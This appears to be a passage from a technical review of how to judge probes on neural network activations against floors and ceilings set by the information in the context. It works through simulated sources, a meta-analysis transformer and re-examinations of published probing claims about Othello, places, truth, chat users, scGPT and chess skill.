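The same paper reports that R² behaves differently for sequences of only four tokens, because the belief states are less diverse. R² divides the error by the variance of the target, so the same error lowers R² more when the posterior varies less between contexts. For the two-type source, the posterior's variance is 0.040 after one token and 0.093 after three. An average squared error of 0.01 would give an R² of 0.75 after one token and 0.89 after three. The error is therefore worth reporting alongside R².

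### Sorting the contexts by ambiguity

Missing information causes errors mainly where the posterior is uncertain, while a failing network or probe can also cause errors where the context makes the answer clear. A researcher can tell the two apart by grouping the test contexts by their exact posterior and comparing the loss in each group with the lowest possible loss for that group.

| Strings | Share of cases | Lowest possible loss | Last token only | Overconfident probe |
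|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tokens equal | 37% | 0.261 | 0.419 | 0.345 |
| Mixed | 63% | 0.611 | 0.724 | 0.765 |

Raw loss is higher on the mixed strings in every column, but much of that is unavoidable. The last-token network's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by 0.157 nats on the uniform strings and 0.113 on the mixed ones. After 111, it supports a probability of only 0.7 when the correct value is 0.927. The overconfident probe shows the opposite pattern, with an excess of 0.084 nats on the uniform strings and 0.154 on the mixed ones.

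It also helps to compare contexts that share a posterior, such as the strings 110 and 011, which both have a posterior of 0.7. The overconfident probe outputs 0.9 for both, so recalibration on held-out data can correct it. A probe on the last-token network outputs 0.3 for 110 and 0.7 for 011. Recalibration can't correct this, because the network computes the same activations for 110 as for 000, where type 1 is much less probable.

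Missing information is easiest to tell from a failure of the model when the context determines the latent variable. In Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment, for example, the hidden cause is certain once its own symbol has appeared. Any error after that point comes from the network or the probe.

### Predicting the residual

Both of these checks assume the researcher has computed the right posterior. The residual test checks this assumption. For a latent with values 0 and 1, the residual is the label minus the posterior, Z − P(Z=1|C). If the posterior is right, the residual averages zero in every context, so nothing computed from the context can predict it. A probe trained to predict the residual from the activations should then have an R² of about zero on held-out data.

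If the probe succeeds, either the posterior is wrong or the activations contain something from outside the declared context. Suppose a researcher computes the posterior from three tokens but records the activations one position too late. After 110, a fourth token of 1 raises the correct probability from 0.7 to 0.845, and a 0 lowers it to 0.5, so the residual averages +0.145 after a 1 and −0.2 after a 0. These averages cancel when weighted by how often each token appears, so a calibration check of the three-token posterior would not reveal the mismatch. But over all strings, a probe that could read the fourth token would explain about 12% of the residual's variance.

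A wrong prior has a similar effect. If 90% of the sources are type 1 and the researcher assumes 50%, the residual after 110 averages 0.255. The residual's overall average also differs from zero, so the researcher could easily spot the mistake by looking at the labels.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applies similar logic to people. It tests whether a forecaster uses information outside the recorded data, and its case study is emergency room physicians' decisions about hospitalization. A positive result there may reflect real expertise, because a physician can see the patient, but a network has access only to its context, so a positive result for a network points to a mistake in the experiment. Brain recordings are closer to the physician's case. Garg notes that neural activity in an animal is not a function of the inputs the experimenters measured, so a probe on it could legitimately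 beat a ceiling calculated from those inputs.

The residual test shows only whether the posterior is a suitable standard. Passing it is not evidence that the network works, because activations of pure noise can't predict the residual either and would also pass.

### Adding context

The last check is to lengthen the context and see whether the score rises with the ceiling. A network that retains only the last token has an R² of 0.160 against the label at every length. This equals the ceiling after one token, but the ceiling rises to 0.371 after three tokens and 0.760 after eleven, so the network's R² against the posterior falls from 1 to 0.432 and then to 0.21. A researcher who tested only one length might not notice that the network retains nothing from earlier tokens.

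If the added text contains no new evidence about the latent, the ceiling does not change, so the score should stay flat. The context with the added text should also be no longer than those in the network's training data, because the network could fail on longer contexts for reasons unrelated to the latent.

### Floor, headroom and share recovered

The last token alone is enough to predict the type of the source with an R² of 0.160, so a probe that scores 0.160 is no evidence that the network combines several tokens. Garg therefore compares each score with a floor as well as the ceiling.

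The floor is the best score reachable from a declared, simpler part of the input, which Garg calls O. If T is the quantity that the probe has to predict,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T).

The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. It is the range in which a score can show that the network has used more than O. The share of headroom recovered is

(probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For three-token strings that end in O, the floor is 0.160, the ceiling is 0.371 and the headroom is 0.211. A probe on the network that stores only the majority can reach an R² of 0.323, recovering 77% of the headroom, while a probe on the last-token network recovers none of it.

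The probe's R² can fall below the floor. If the floor is above zero and the network retained no information, the R² would be 0 and the share would be negative. If the floor is zero, the share is the probe's R² divided by the ceiling. This quotient equals the R² of the probe's outputs against the posterior mean.

The result depends on what counts as simple, so Garg advises choosing O before looking at any probe scores. When several choices are reasonable, he uses a series of floors, each based on more of the input than the last. The share is also unreliable when the headroom is small. An error of 0.01 in the probe's R² changes the share by about 5 percentage points when the headroom is 0.211, but by 50 points when it is 0.02.

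### Two ways to lose headroom

Headroom measures how much the rest of the context changes the best prediction. Garg proves that

headroom × Var(T) = E[Var(E[T|C] − E[T|O] | O)],

where the difference inside the variance is the change in the best prediction of T when the full context replaces O. He considers targets T that depend on O and on a latent Z, which the network has to infer from the rest of the context. There are then two reasons why the best prediction might hardly change.

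The first is weak target sensitivity. If T barely depends on Z, knowing Z barely helps predict T, even if the context fully determines Z, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. If changing Z by one unit changes T by at most L(O), the headroom is at most E[L(O)² Var(Z|O)] / Var(T).

The other case is weak identification. T may depend strongly on Z, but the context adds almost no information about Z beyond what O gives, so the ceiling is close to the floor. If T varies by at most M as Z changes, the headroom is at most M² I(X;Z|O) / (2 Var(T)), where X is the part of the context outside O and the information is in nats.

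Garg separated the two effects in simulated genetic data. Each example was a gene measured in 40 cells, and the latent was how much the gene's activity truly varied between cells. He made this variation harder to infer by discarding some of the measurements. Separately, he changed the target so that it depended mostly on measurement noise and hardly on the true variation. The headroom was 0.87 with full data and the original target, and it disappeared when either change was large enough.

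When a score falls, changes in the floor and ceiling show whether the data changed. A higher floor means the latent variable matters less to the target, and a lower ceiling means the context contains less information about the latent variable. If the probe recovers a smaller share of the gap between floor and ceiling, that points to the network or the probe instead.

### The meta-analysis experiment

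Garg's October 2026 experiment on meta-analysis, the task of combining noisy studies, shows why the share of the headroom matters. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score fell sharply, but the probe recovered about the same share. In each simulated example, 32 studies estimate an overall effect μ. The true effect varies between studies with variance τ², called the heterogeneity, and study i adds sampling error with variance σᵢ². A transformer has to predict μ from each study's result and sampling variance, without being given τ².

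Someone who knew τ² would give study i the weight 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). If τ² is small, precise studies should count for much more than noisy ones, and if it is large, all the studies should count almost equally. To weight the studies well, a network therefore has to estimate τ² from how much more the results vary than sampling error explains.

Garg probed for τ² and for the logarithm of the total weight, ln Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), which measures how much information the studies provide together. O consists of the sampling variances, and the full context adds the studies' results. He computed the ceiling by averaging each target over the exact posterior for τ², and the floor by averaging it over the prior.

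In the training data, τ² ranged from 0 to 0.5, and sampling error made up 31% of a typical study's total variance. Garg then tested the networks on smaller, noisier studies with τ² between 0 and 1.5, where sampling error typically made up 71% of the total variance. The table gives averages over five training runs of the largest network.

| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom | Probe's R² | Share recovered |
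|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight (log) | original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Total weight (log) | shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Heterogeneity τ² | original | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Heterogeneity τ² | shifted | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

For the total weight, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. If the probe had recovered the same share of the headroom as before, it would have scored 0.38. The share actually rose from 0.78 to 0.82, but shares varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08, so this is no evidence of an improvement. It does contradict the idea, suggested by the fall in R² alone, that the representation got much worse.

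About four fifths of the lost headroom came from the falling ceiling and the rest from the rising floor, so weak identification was the main cause. For τ² itself it was the only cause, because τ² is the latent variable and the sampling variances contain no information about it.

These scores don't all come from linear probes, because at each layer Garg used separate data to choose between ridge regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. With linear probes alone, the R² for the total weight fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Linear regression on summaries of the input, including a standard estimate of τ², reached 0.63 and 0.41. The linear probe therefore recovered nearly everything available from those summaries.

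### A sound representation and a bad prediction

The same networks predicted μ much worse on the shifted data. Garg compared their errors with those of an oracle given τ². For all but the smallest network size, the networks' mean squared error was within 3% of the oracle's on the original data and 2.1 to 2.6 times the oracle's on the shifted data.

In absolute terms, the largest network's error rose twelvefold. The oracle's error rose about sixfold by the same figures, because the shifted studies are noisier. The added noise therefore explains a factor of about six, and the remaining factor of about two needs another explanation.

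The oracle is given τ² and the network is not, and Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without it. But the oracle's advantage is probably small. For studies typical of the shifted data, an estimator that always assumed τ² = 0.75, the middle of the new range, would have an error only about 2% above the oracle's even if τ² were actually 0. Most of the excess error must therefore come from the network, which predicted μ badly even though it still contained information about the right weights.

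A probe can't detect this kind of failure, because it shows only that the information is available. A probe refitted on the shifted data could also adapt to changes in the activations, while the network's output layer stays fixed. To test whether a model uses the information, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* copies activations from one run of the model into another. On a key-value binding task, copying a learned subspace restored Qwen2.5-7B's outputs with a score of 0.254, compared with 0.008 for a random subspace.

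Garg's work is a single-author preprint, and its networks are small, with 3,345 to 793,601 parameters. He excluded the smallest size from the comparison because it did not learn the task reliably. The exact ceilings make the result unusually clear, but we don't yet know whether large language models respond to a shift in the same way.

### A better score without new information

*Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much the activations add to a baseline. It fits one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline together with the activations, and takes the reduction in loss as the activations' contribution. Unlike comparing a probe on the activations alone with one on the baseline alone, this doesn't penalise a network for discarding information that the baseline already supplies.

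This gain also depends on the data. In the meta-analysis experiment, adding the activations to the sampling variances raised the linear probe's R² for the total weight by 0.58 on the original data and by 0.31 on the shifted data. The headroom, also estimated with linear probes, fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the ratio of gain to headroom was about 0.95 on both datasets.

A more serious problem is that the score can improve even when the added input contains no new information. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, from September 2026, gives the example described earlier, in which adding O² to a linear probe that already has O lowers the log loss by 0.0257 nats, even with unlimited data. Because O determines O², only the probe's own error in the three-part split has shrunk.

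The paper also tests how often such false gains occur in practice. It studies image classifiers with routing signals, internal values that control how the network combines or skips its parts. Probes that receive both these signals and the classifier's confidence are often better at predicting whether its answer is correct than probes that receive only the confidence. Researchers commonly take this as evidence that routing contains information about errors that the output lacks.

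To test that inference, Liang and colleagues kept the real outputs and routing signals of six classifiers but replaced the correctness labels. They drew each new label at random, with a probability that depended only on the classifier's confidence, so routing could not add any information. A small neural network used as a probe still showed a significant gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations, whereas a linear probe never did.

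Most of the apparent gain from routing arose because the rule for when to stop training chose too early a version of the baseline, the probe without routing. The software kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, but the comparison used log loss and the Brier score. Versions with nearly the same accuracy can have very different log losses. On average, the rule chose epoch 18 for the baseline, while selection by log loss would have chosen epoch 56. The earlier version's log loss was 0.0264 nats above that of the true probabilities, compared with 0.0007 for the later one.

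To confirm this, Liang and colleagues trained each probe for 100 epochs and picked two versions from the same run, one by accuracy and one by log loss. False gains appeared in 50 of 120 evaluations with the version picked by accuracy and in none with the version picked by log loss. The counts were 83 and 0 in a second implementation, and 80 and 0 when random noise replaced the routing signals, so the false gains didn't depend on any structure in the routing.

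Even with the corrected stopping rule, the comparison missed a planted signal worth about 0.005 nats in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test detected the signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test reassigns the routing signals among examples while approximately preserving their relation to the outputs, refits the probe each time, and checks whether the real assignment gives an unusually low loss. Without a planted signal, the test gave one false alarm in 40 trials.

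The same kind of control works for the residual test when the exact posterior is available. The researcher draws artificial labels from the posterior, so that the activations can't predict the residual, and runs the whole procedure on them. If the test still detects a signal, the fitting or the stopping rule is at fault. Adding a known weak signal to the artificial labels shows how large a real leak must be for the test to detect it.

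## How is the ceiling found when the data-generating process is unknown, and how do published probes fare against it?

An exact posterior is available only for simulated sources and for games with known rules. Nobody can write down the process that links a chess player's rating to their moves, or a chat user's age to their messages, so the ceiling for such latents has to be estimated from data. The ceiling is in the denominator of the share of headroom recovered, so an estimate that is too low makes the network look better than it is.

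### Training strong predictors on the full input

The most direct method is to train several strong predictors on the full context and use the best one's score as an estimate of the ceiling. A researcher fits the predictors on one part of the data, selects the best one on another part, and scores it once on a third. No function of the context can score above the ceiling, so apart from sampling noise the estimate is at or below it. The estimate can be far below the ceiling if there are too few examples or the predictors are unsuited to the problem.

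Garg tested this method in October 2026 on two simulated tasks whose exact ceilings are known, the meta-analysis task and a model of gene activity in single cells. He used the same bank of predictors from which he chose his probes. The estimates were close to the exact values on both tasks, even when he discarded most of the simulated gene counts. With all the counts, the estimated ceiling was 0.87 and the exact ceiling was 0.88.

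But the bank's inputs for the meta-analysis task included a standard estimate of the hidden heterogeneity, and those for the gene task included likelihoods computed from the formula that generated the data. Someone who doesn't know the process can't supply such inputs, so the match shows how well the method works under favourable conditions.

A weaker bank can badly underestimate the ceiling. With linear regression alone, the estimated ceiling for the total weight in the meta-analysis task was 0.63, while the exact ceiling was 0.82. The linear probe on the network therefore appeared to recover 95% of the headroom when it actually recovered about 73%.

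One of Garg's applications to real data may have the same problem. He fine-tuned TabPFN, a network pretrained on tables of data, to predict the gap between two energy levels of a molecule, then probed it for each level. For the lower level, coarse molecular properties gave a floor of 0.39, the bank gave a ceiling of 0.63, and the probe scored 0.56, or 69% of the headroom. But the energies come from a quantum-chemical calculation based on the positions of the atoms, so a complete description of the molecule's geometry would determine them. The bank received a summary of the distances between atoms, which may not fully determine the energies, but the ceiling could still be well above 0.63. If it were 1, the probe would have recovered only 27% of the headroom.

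Two checks can reveal that a ceiling estimate is too low. An estimate below the probe's population score is too low, because the network and the probe together are also a predictor from the context, and the ceiling is at least as high as any such predictor's score. If the bank's score is still rising as the researcher adds training examples, more data would probably raise the estimate.

### A larger model as the reference

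A large language model can also serve as the strong predictor. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used one to separate the part of a smaller model's uncertainty that a better model could resolve from the rest. A model that can't complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a fact about Sweden, but after "Vänern is" many continuations are reasonable, and no amount of knowledge would single one out.

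"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" (Ahdritz et al., 2024) tested LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. The experiment used tokens for which the small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. A token was labeled knowable if the large model's entropy was close to zero and unknowable if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. A linear probe on the small model's activations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.93, while a threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, reached 0.79 on computer code.

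These scores are for an easier version of the task, because the selection left out tokens for which the large model was moderately uncertain. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those tokens, accuracy fell from 85% to about 75%. The ceiling for this probe is 1 in either case, since the text determines the large model's entropy.

Another method was meant to work without the large model. It gave the small model a prompt together with one of the model's own candidate answers, then repeated the prompt and checked whether the model copied the answer. The model was expected to copy the answer if it lacked a fact, but not if many continuations were equally good. This test separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and failed for the Pythia models.

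When a large model is used to estimate the ceiling, its average log loss on the true values can only overstate the uncertainty that the context leaves, as with any trained predictor. The entropy of its predictions can understate that uncertainty, because an overconfident model can have a lower entropy than the true posterior. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models have gaps in their knowledge, which put some knowable tokens in the unknowable group. They used new articles to avoid the opposite error, which memorised test text would cause.

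### Several labels for the same context

Labeling each example twice can show whether a model is uncertain because the examples are ambiguous or because it can't tell clear examples apart. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with X-rays. Suppose a model gives every scan in some group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. With one label per scan, the two situations look the same no matter how many scans are labeled, but the accuracy ceiling is 50% if the scans are ambiguous and 100% if they are clear. With two independent labels per scan, the labels disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

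The rate of disagreement gives the R² ceiling directly. In a context where the posterior probability is p, two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the posterior variance. Therefore

R² ceiling = 1 − (rate of disagreement) / (2 Var(Z)).

For the two-type source after three tokens, the rate is 0.3147 and the variance of Z is 0.25, which gives the correct ceiling of 0.371. Ahdritz and colleagues similarly prove that two labels per example are enough to separate the two sources of uncertainty under squared error.

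Estimating the accuracy ceiling takes more labels. Averaging the share of the most common label in each context gives too high an estimate, because that label's share of a small sample tends to exceed its true probability. For the same three-token strings, the estimate is 1 with one label per string, 0.843 with two and 0.792 with ten, while the true ceiling is 0.784.

These formulas work only if the labels are independent draws from the posterior, and human judgements often aren't. If ten experts who know how the two-type source works see the string 110, all ten will answer "type 1". Their agreement suggests a ceiling of 100% for that string, but the correct figure is 70%. Careless annotators make the estimated ceiling too low by disagreeing about texts that leave no real doubt.

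Repeated judgements give the right ceiling if the target is a judgement, such as whether a randomly chosen reader would call a comment sarcastic. They can't replace repeated draws of a latent that has only one true value per text, such as the rating of the player in a particular game. Ahdritz and colleagues note that health outcomes have the same limitation because they occur once per patient.

### Nearest neighbours and direct estimates

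If each context has only one label, a researcher can compare it with the label of the most similar context in the data. When two contexts are so alike that they have the same posterior, their labels behave like two independent labels for one context. Their rate of disagreement, e, is the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts that each example has the same label as its closest match. For a latent with two values, the result of Cover and Hart then bounds the Bayes error ε:

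(1 − √(1 − 2e)) / 2 ≤ ε ≤ e.

With e = 0.3147, the accuracy ceiling for the three-token strings lies between 68.5% and 80.4%.

The bounds assume unlimited data, in which every context has a near-identical neighbour. Long texts rarely have one in a finite dataset. The nearest neighbour may then have a very different posterior, so the labels disagree too often and the estimated ceiling is too low. In the worst case, with two equally common values, the neighbours' labels are unrelated, so e is 0.5 and the formula puts the ceiling at 50% however much the text reveals about the latent variable.

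Measuring similarity between activations instead of texts may produce closer neighbours, but the result then bounds the error given the activations rather than the texts, and that error includes the effect of any information the network lost.

Direct estimators of the Bayes error estimate the posterior for each context and average the probability that the best guess is wrong, so they don't need a classifier's error rate. If the posteriors come from an overconfident predictor, the estimated ceiling is too high. For example, the overconfident probe that outputs 0.90 and 0.99 instead of 0.70 and 0.927 would give an accuracy ceiling of 93.3% for three-token strings. If the predictor is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so the estimate has the same downward bias as the best score from a predictor bank.

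### Simulated data

A simulation with a known posterior gives an exact ceiling, but only for the simulated data. Real text may contain clues that the simulation leaves out, which would raise the ceiling, or repeat the same evidence more often, which would lower it. With Jerpelea's planted latent, the text looks natural and the posterior is still exact, but his ceiling of 0.762 applies only to that latent.

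I think simulations are more useful for testing the other methods. If a predictor bank falls well short of the exact ceiling on simulated data of the same size and difficulty, its estimate for the real data is probably too low as well. The test is fair only if none of the bank's inputs depend on knowing how the simulation works.

### What the network could have known

Predictors trained on labelled examples can learn how the two-type source works, because there are only two probabilities to learn. But labelled examples of other cities teach a predictor almost nothing about where Lagos is, while a language model's training data may include that location many times.

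Friedl, Ward and colleagues point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that an AI system can receive information in its context or through training. They also treat "latent" as relative to an observer. In one example, a drone's camera and laser scanner send the same data to a human and an AI system. Neither observes an object's size directly, but the AI system may estimate it much better because the human can't interpret the raw scanner data.

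Uncertainty given the prompt alone is therefore the wrong limit for facts. A reader who knew no geography would be very unsure where Lagos is, but the name determines the coordinates, and a network can know them. If D is the text on which the network was trained, the relevant limit is

R² ≤ 1 − E[Var(Z|C, D)] / Var(Z).

The remaining variance is close to zero for well-known cities. It may be large for a village that the training text never mentions, although the spelling of the name may still suggest a country. This is consistent with the general proof that no probe can score higher than the context allows, because the optimal observer in that proof knows the data-generating process, which for cities includes the map. The new formula is stricter because it counts only what could be learned from the training text, but nobody can calculate it for a real language model.

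Whether uncertainty can be removed depends on what information one can obtain. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which usually counts as irreducibly random, although someone who knew the coin's complete physical state could predict it better than chance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a class of data that one could acquire. A single sample from one source may remove uncertainty that no amount of data from another source would reduce. For example, one line from an atlas would help a predictor locate Lagos far more than a thousand more labelled cities, which would barely help. Anyone reporting a ceiling should therefore state what information it assumes.

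### Othello

Garg also re-examined four published claims about what language models represent. He calculated each floor from a surface description of the input, without a language model. The place scores in the table are R² values for Llama-2-70B, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Target of the probe | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board as black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | exactly 1 | −0.30 |
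| Othello board as black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | exactly 1 | 0.45 |
| Othello board as mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | exactly 1 | 0.92 |
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | set to 1 | 0.77 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | set to 1 | 0.04 |
| Truth of translations, probe trained on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | set to 1 | 0.94 |
| Gender of a chat user | 0.92 | 0.94 | set to 1 | 0.27 |
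| Education of a chat user | 0.97 | 0.96 | set to 1 | −0.24 |

In 2022, Li and colleagues trained the Othello network on lists of moves and probed it for the board, which the moves determine. Garg's floor uses the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc, so the headroom above it measures what the flips add. A linear probe for black, white or empty squares scores 0.74, below the floor of 0.80, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips.

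But the network does track the discs' colours. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, and in Garg's version of this test a linear probe reaches 0.99. Converting these labels to colours requires combining them with whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. A linear probe can't do this, for the same reason it can't read log-odds whose sign a second entry flips. Anyone who knows whose turn it is could convert the 0.99 probe's answers into colours, so nearly all of the black/white probe's shortfall comes from its linear form.

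Adding the activations to the floor's inputs produces the same pattern. It raises a linear probe's accuracy by 0.18 for mine/theirs/empty but not at all for black/white/empty. In chess, Karvonen avoided the problem by fitting separate probes at White's moves and at Black's moves.

### Places and truth

Garg could not estimate the ceiling for places and truth because his predictors would have needed knowledge that the labelled examples don't contain, so he set it to 1. If the true ceiling is lower, the positive shares in the table are too low. But his floors may also be too low, which would make the shares too high, so he treats the shares as approximate.

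Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. Short letter sequences in the names predict coordinates worldwide with an R² of 0.61, but the probes do much better. In New York City, where names often contain a borough or a street number, the letters alone give 0.33. The probe scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score is too close to 0.33 to show that its activations contain any information about the city beyond what is in the names. The training text may also contain little information about where many of these places are, in which case the true ceiling is well below 1.

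Marks and Tegmark's 2023 claim about truth holds up well when probes transfer between unrelated topics. A probe trained on statements comparing numbers was right about Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while predictors trained on the wording did no better than chance. Within the number comparisons, however, predictors that used only the wording were right 97% to 99% of the time. With a 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was right about "smaller than" statements 7% of the time. The wording-based predictor was always wrong on this test, because the cues it had learned indicated the opposite answer in the new statements. The probe had probably learned much the same cues.

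### Attributes of a chat user

In 2024, Chen and colleagues probed Llama-2-Chat for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes that read the activations after a question about the user scored 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's predictors, which used only counts of words and letter sequences in the conversation, scored 0.92 to 0.98. The probes that Chen and colleagues used to steer the model scored 0.91 to 0.96, lower than Garg's predictors for every attribute.

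Even with the ceiling set to 1, the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so the table's shares for gender and education mean very little.

The scores are so high because language models played the users and wrote the messages to reveal the attribute. Predictors given only the text of the user's messages score 0.91 to 0.98. When Garg trained his predictors on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes he could test. The predictors had therefore relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the messages.

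Real users don't usually write to reveal their age, so their conversations would only partially identify it, and the ceiling would presumably be lower. A probe that scored 0.8 on those conversations might represent the user better than one that scores 0.98 on the role-played data. The published accuracies don't show whether the model represents its user, because testing that requires conversations in which the wording alone reveals much less.

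### Gene variability in scGPT

scGPT is a network pretrained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Garg probed it for a quantity that depends on both the measurement noise for a gene and how much the gene's activity truly varies between cells. The floor uses only the sequencing depth, which determines the measurement noise.

Nobody knows the true variability of real genes, so Garg split the cells of each data set at random, estimated the variability from one half, and gave the other half to scGPT and the predictor bank. Without this split, the bank could have reached a ceiling close to 1 just by recomputing the target from the same cells.

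| Data set | Floor | Estimated ceiling | Probe's R² | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The raw scores for the top two data sets differ by 0.24, but the shares are almost the same. Most of the difference comes from the floor, because sequencing depth alone predicts the target much better in the 10k human data.

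The ceilings are estimates from a predictor bank, so they are probably too low and the shares somewhat too high. The error can't be large, though, because raising the ceiling for the breast data from 0.87 to 0.97 would lower the share only from 28% to about 24%. Garg's probe also used only 64 summary dimensions of scGPT's activations, so it may have missed information in the network. His conclusion that scGPT only partially represents the variability is therefore safest when limited to those 64 dimensions.

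### Chess skill

Chess moves reveal only part of a player's skill, so 1 would be a poor approximation of the ceiling. Karvonen trained his larger network, which has 50 million parameters, on the text of 16 million games from the website Lichess. A probe on the network's activations between turns 25 and 35 classified players as below 1550 or above 2050 in Elo rating, the standard numerical scale of chess strength. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

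The ceiling must be at least 90.5%, apart from sampling noise, because the network and probe together reach that score by predicting skill from the moves. If the untrained copy's score is the floor, the trained network recovers between 69% and 100% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Missing information can't fully explain why the probe on Karvonen's smaller network scored only 88.6%, since the larger network's probe scored higher using the same moves.

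The ceiling also depends on which players are in the data set. Karvonen first tried to predict the rating itself, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network. Most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor predictor had a fairly small error. Removing players rated between 1550 and 2050 made the task much easier, although the remaining players' moves were no more informative than before.

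To calculate the posterior, a researcher would need to know how often players of each rating choose each move. For two particular ratings, strong and weak, the log-odds after t moves would be

prior log-odds + Σ ln( P(moveₜ | position, strong) / P(moveₜ | position, weak) ),

if a player's choices depended only on the position and the rating. The posterior for the two groups would then average over all the ratings in each group. The opponent's moves count as evidence too if players tend to face others of similar strength. According to *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026), early statistical work already used probabilistic models of move quality to infer a player's strength. The quality of the moves isn't the whole of the evidence, however, because two equally good moves may be popular at different levels.

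A practical alternative is to train a strong predictor on the same games. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, built a similar predictor using over a million Lichess games and got an average error of 182 points. This error can't be compared directly with Karvonen's 150 points because the games and the spread of ratings are different. Their network also received the players' thinking times, which Karvonen's did not. It reads each game in both directions, so it would need games cut off at turn 25 to give a ceiling for that turn.

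Other work suggests that small differences in skill are hard to detect from a single game. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes an earlier method that needed 26 chess games to identify a player's rank with over 80% accuracy. Karvonen's higher score from part of one game is consistent with this, because his two groups of players are at least 500 rating points apart.

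A good estimate of the ceiling would need a predictor trained on the moves alone, for the same two groups and up to the same turn. Its score would be a lower bound on the ceiling. To estimate how large the gap might be, a researcher could fit a model of move choices at each rating, simulate games from it, and compare the predictor's score on those games with the exact posterior's.

Real games also provide a check in the opening, where many players reach the same sequence of moves. The share of strong players among them estimates the posterior for that sequence without any model. This stops working long before turn 25. Karvonen found that by the tenth turn, none of 100 games he looked at matched any game in the training data.
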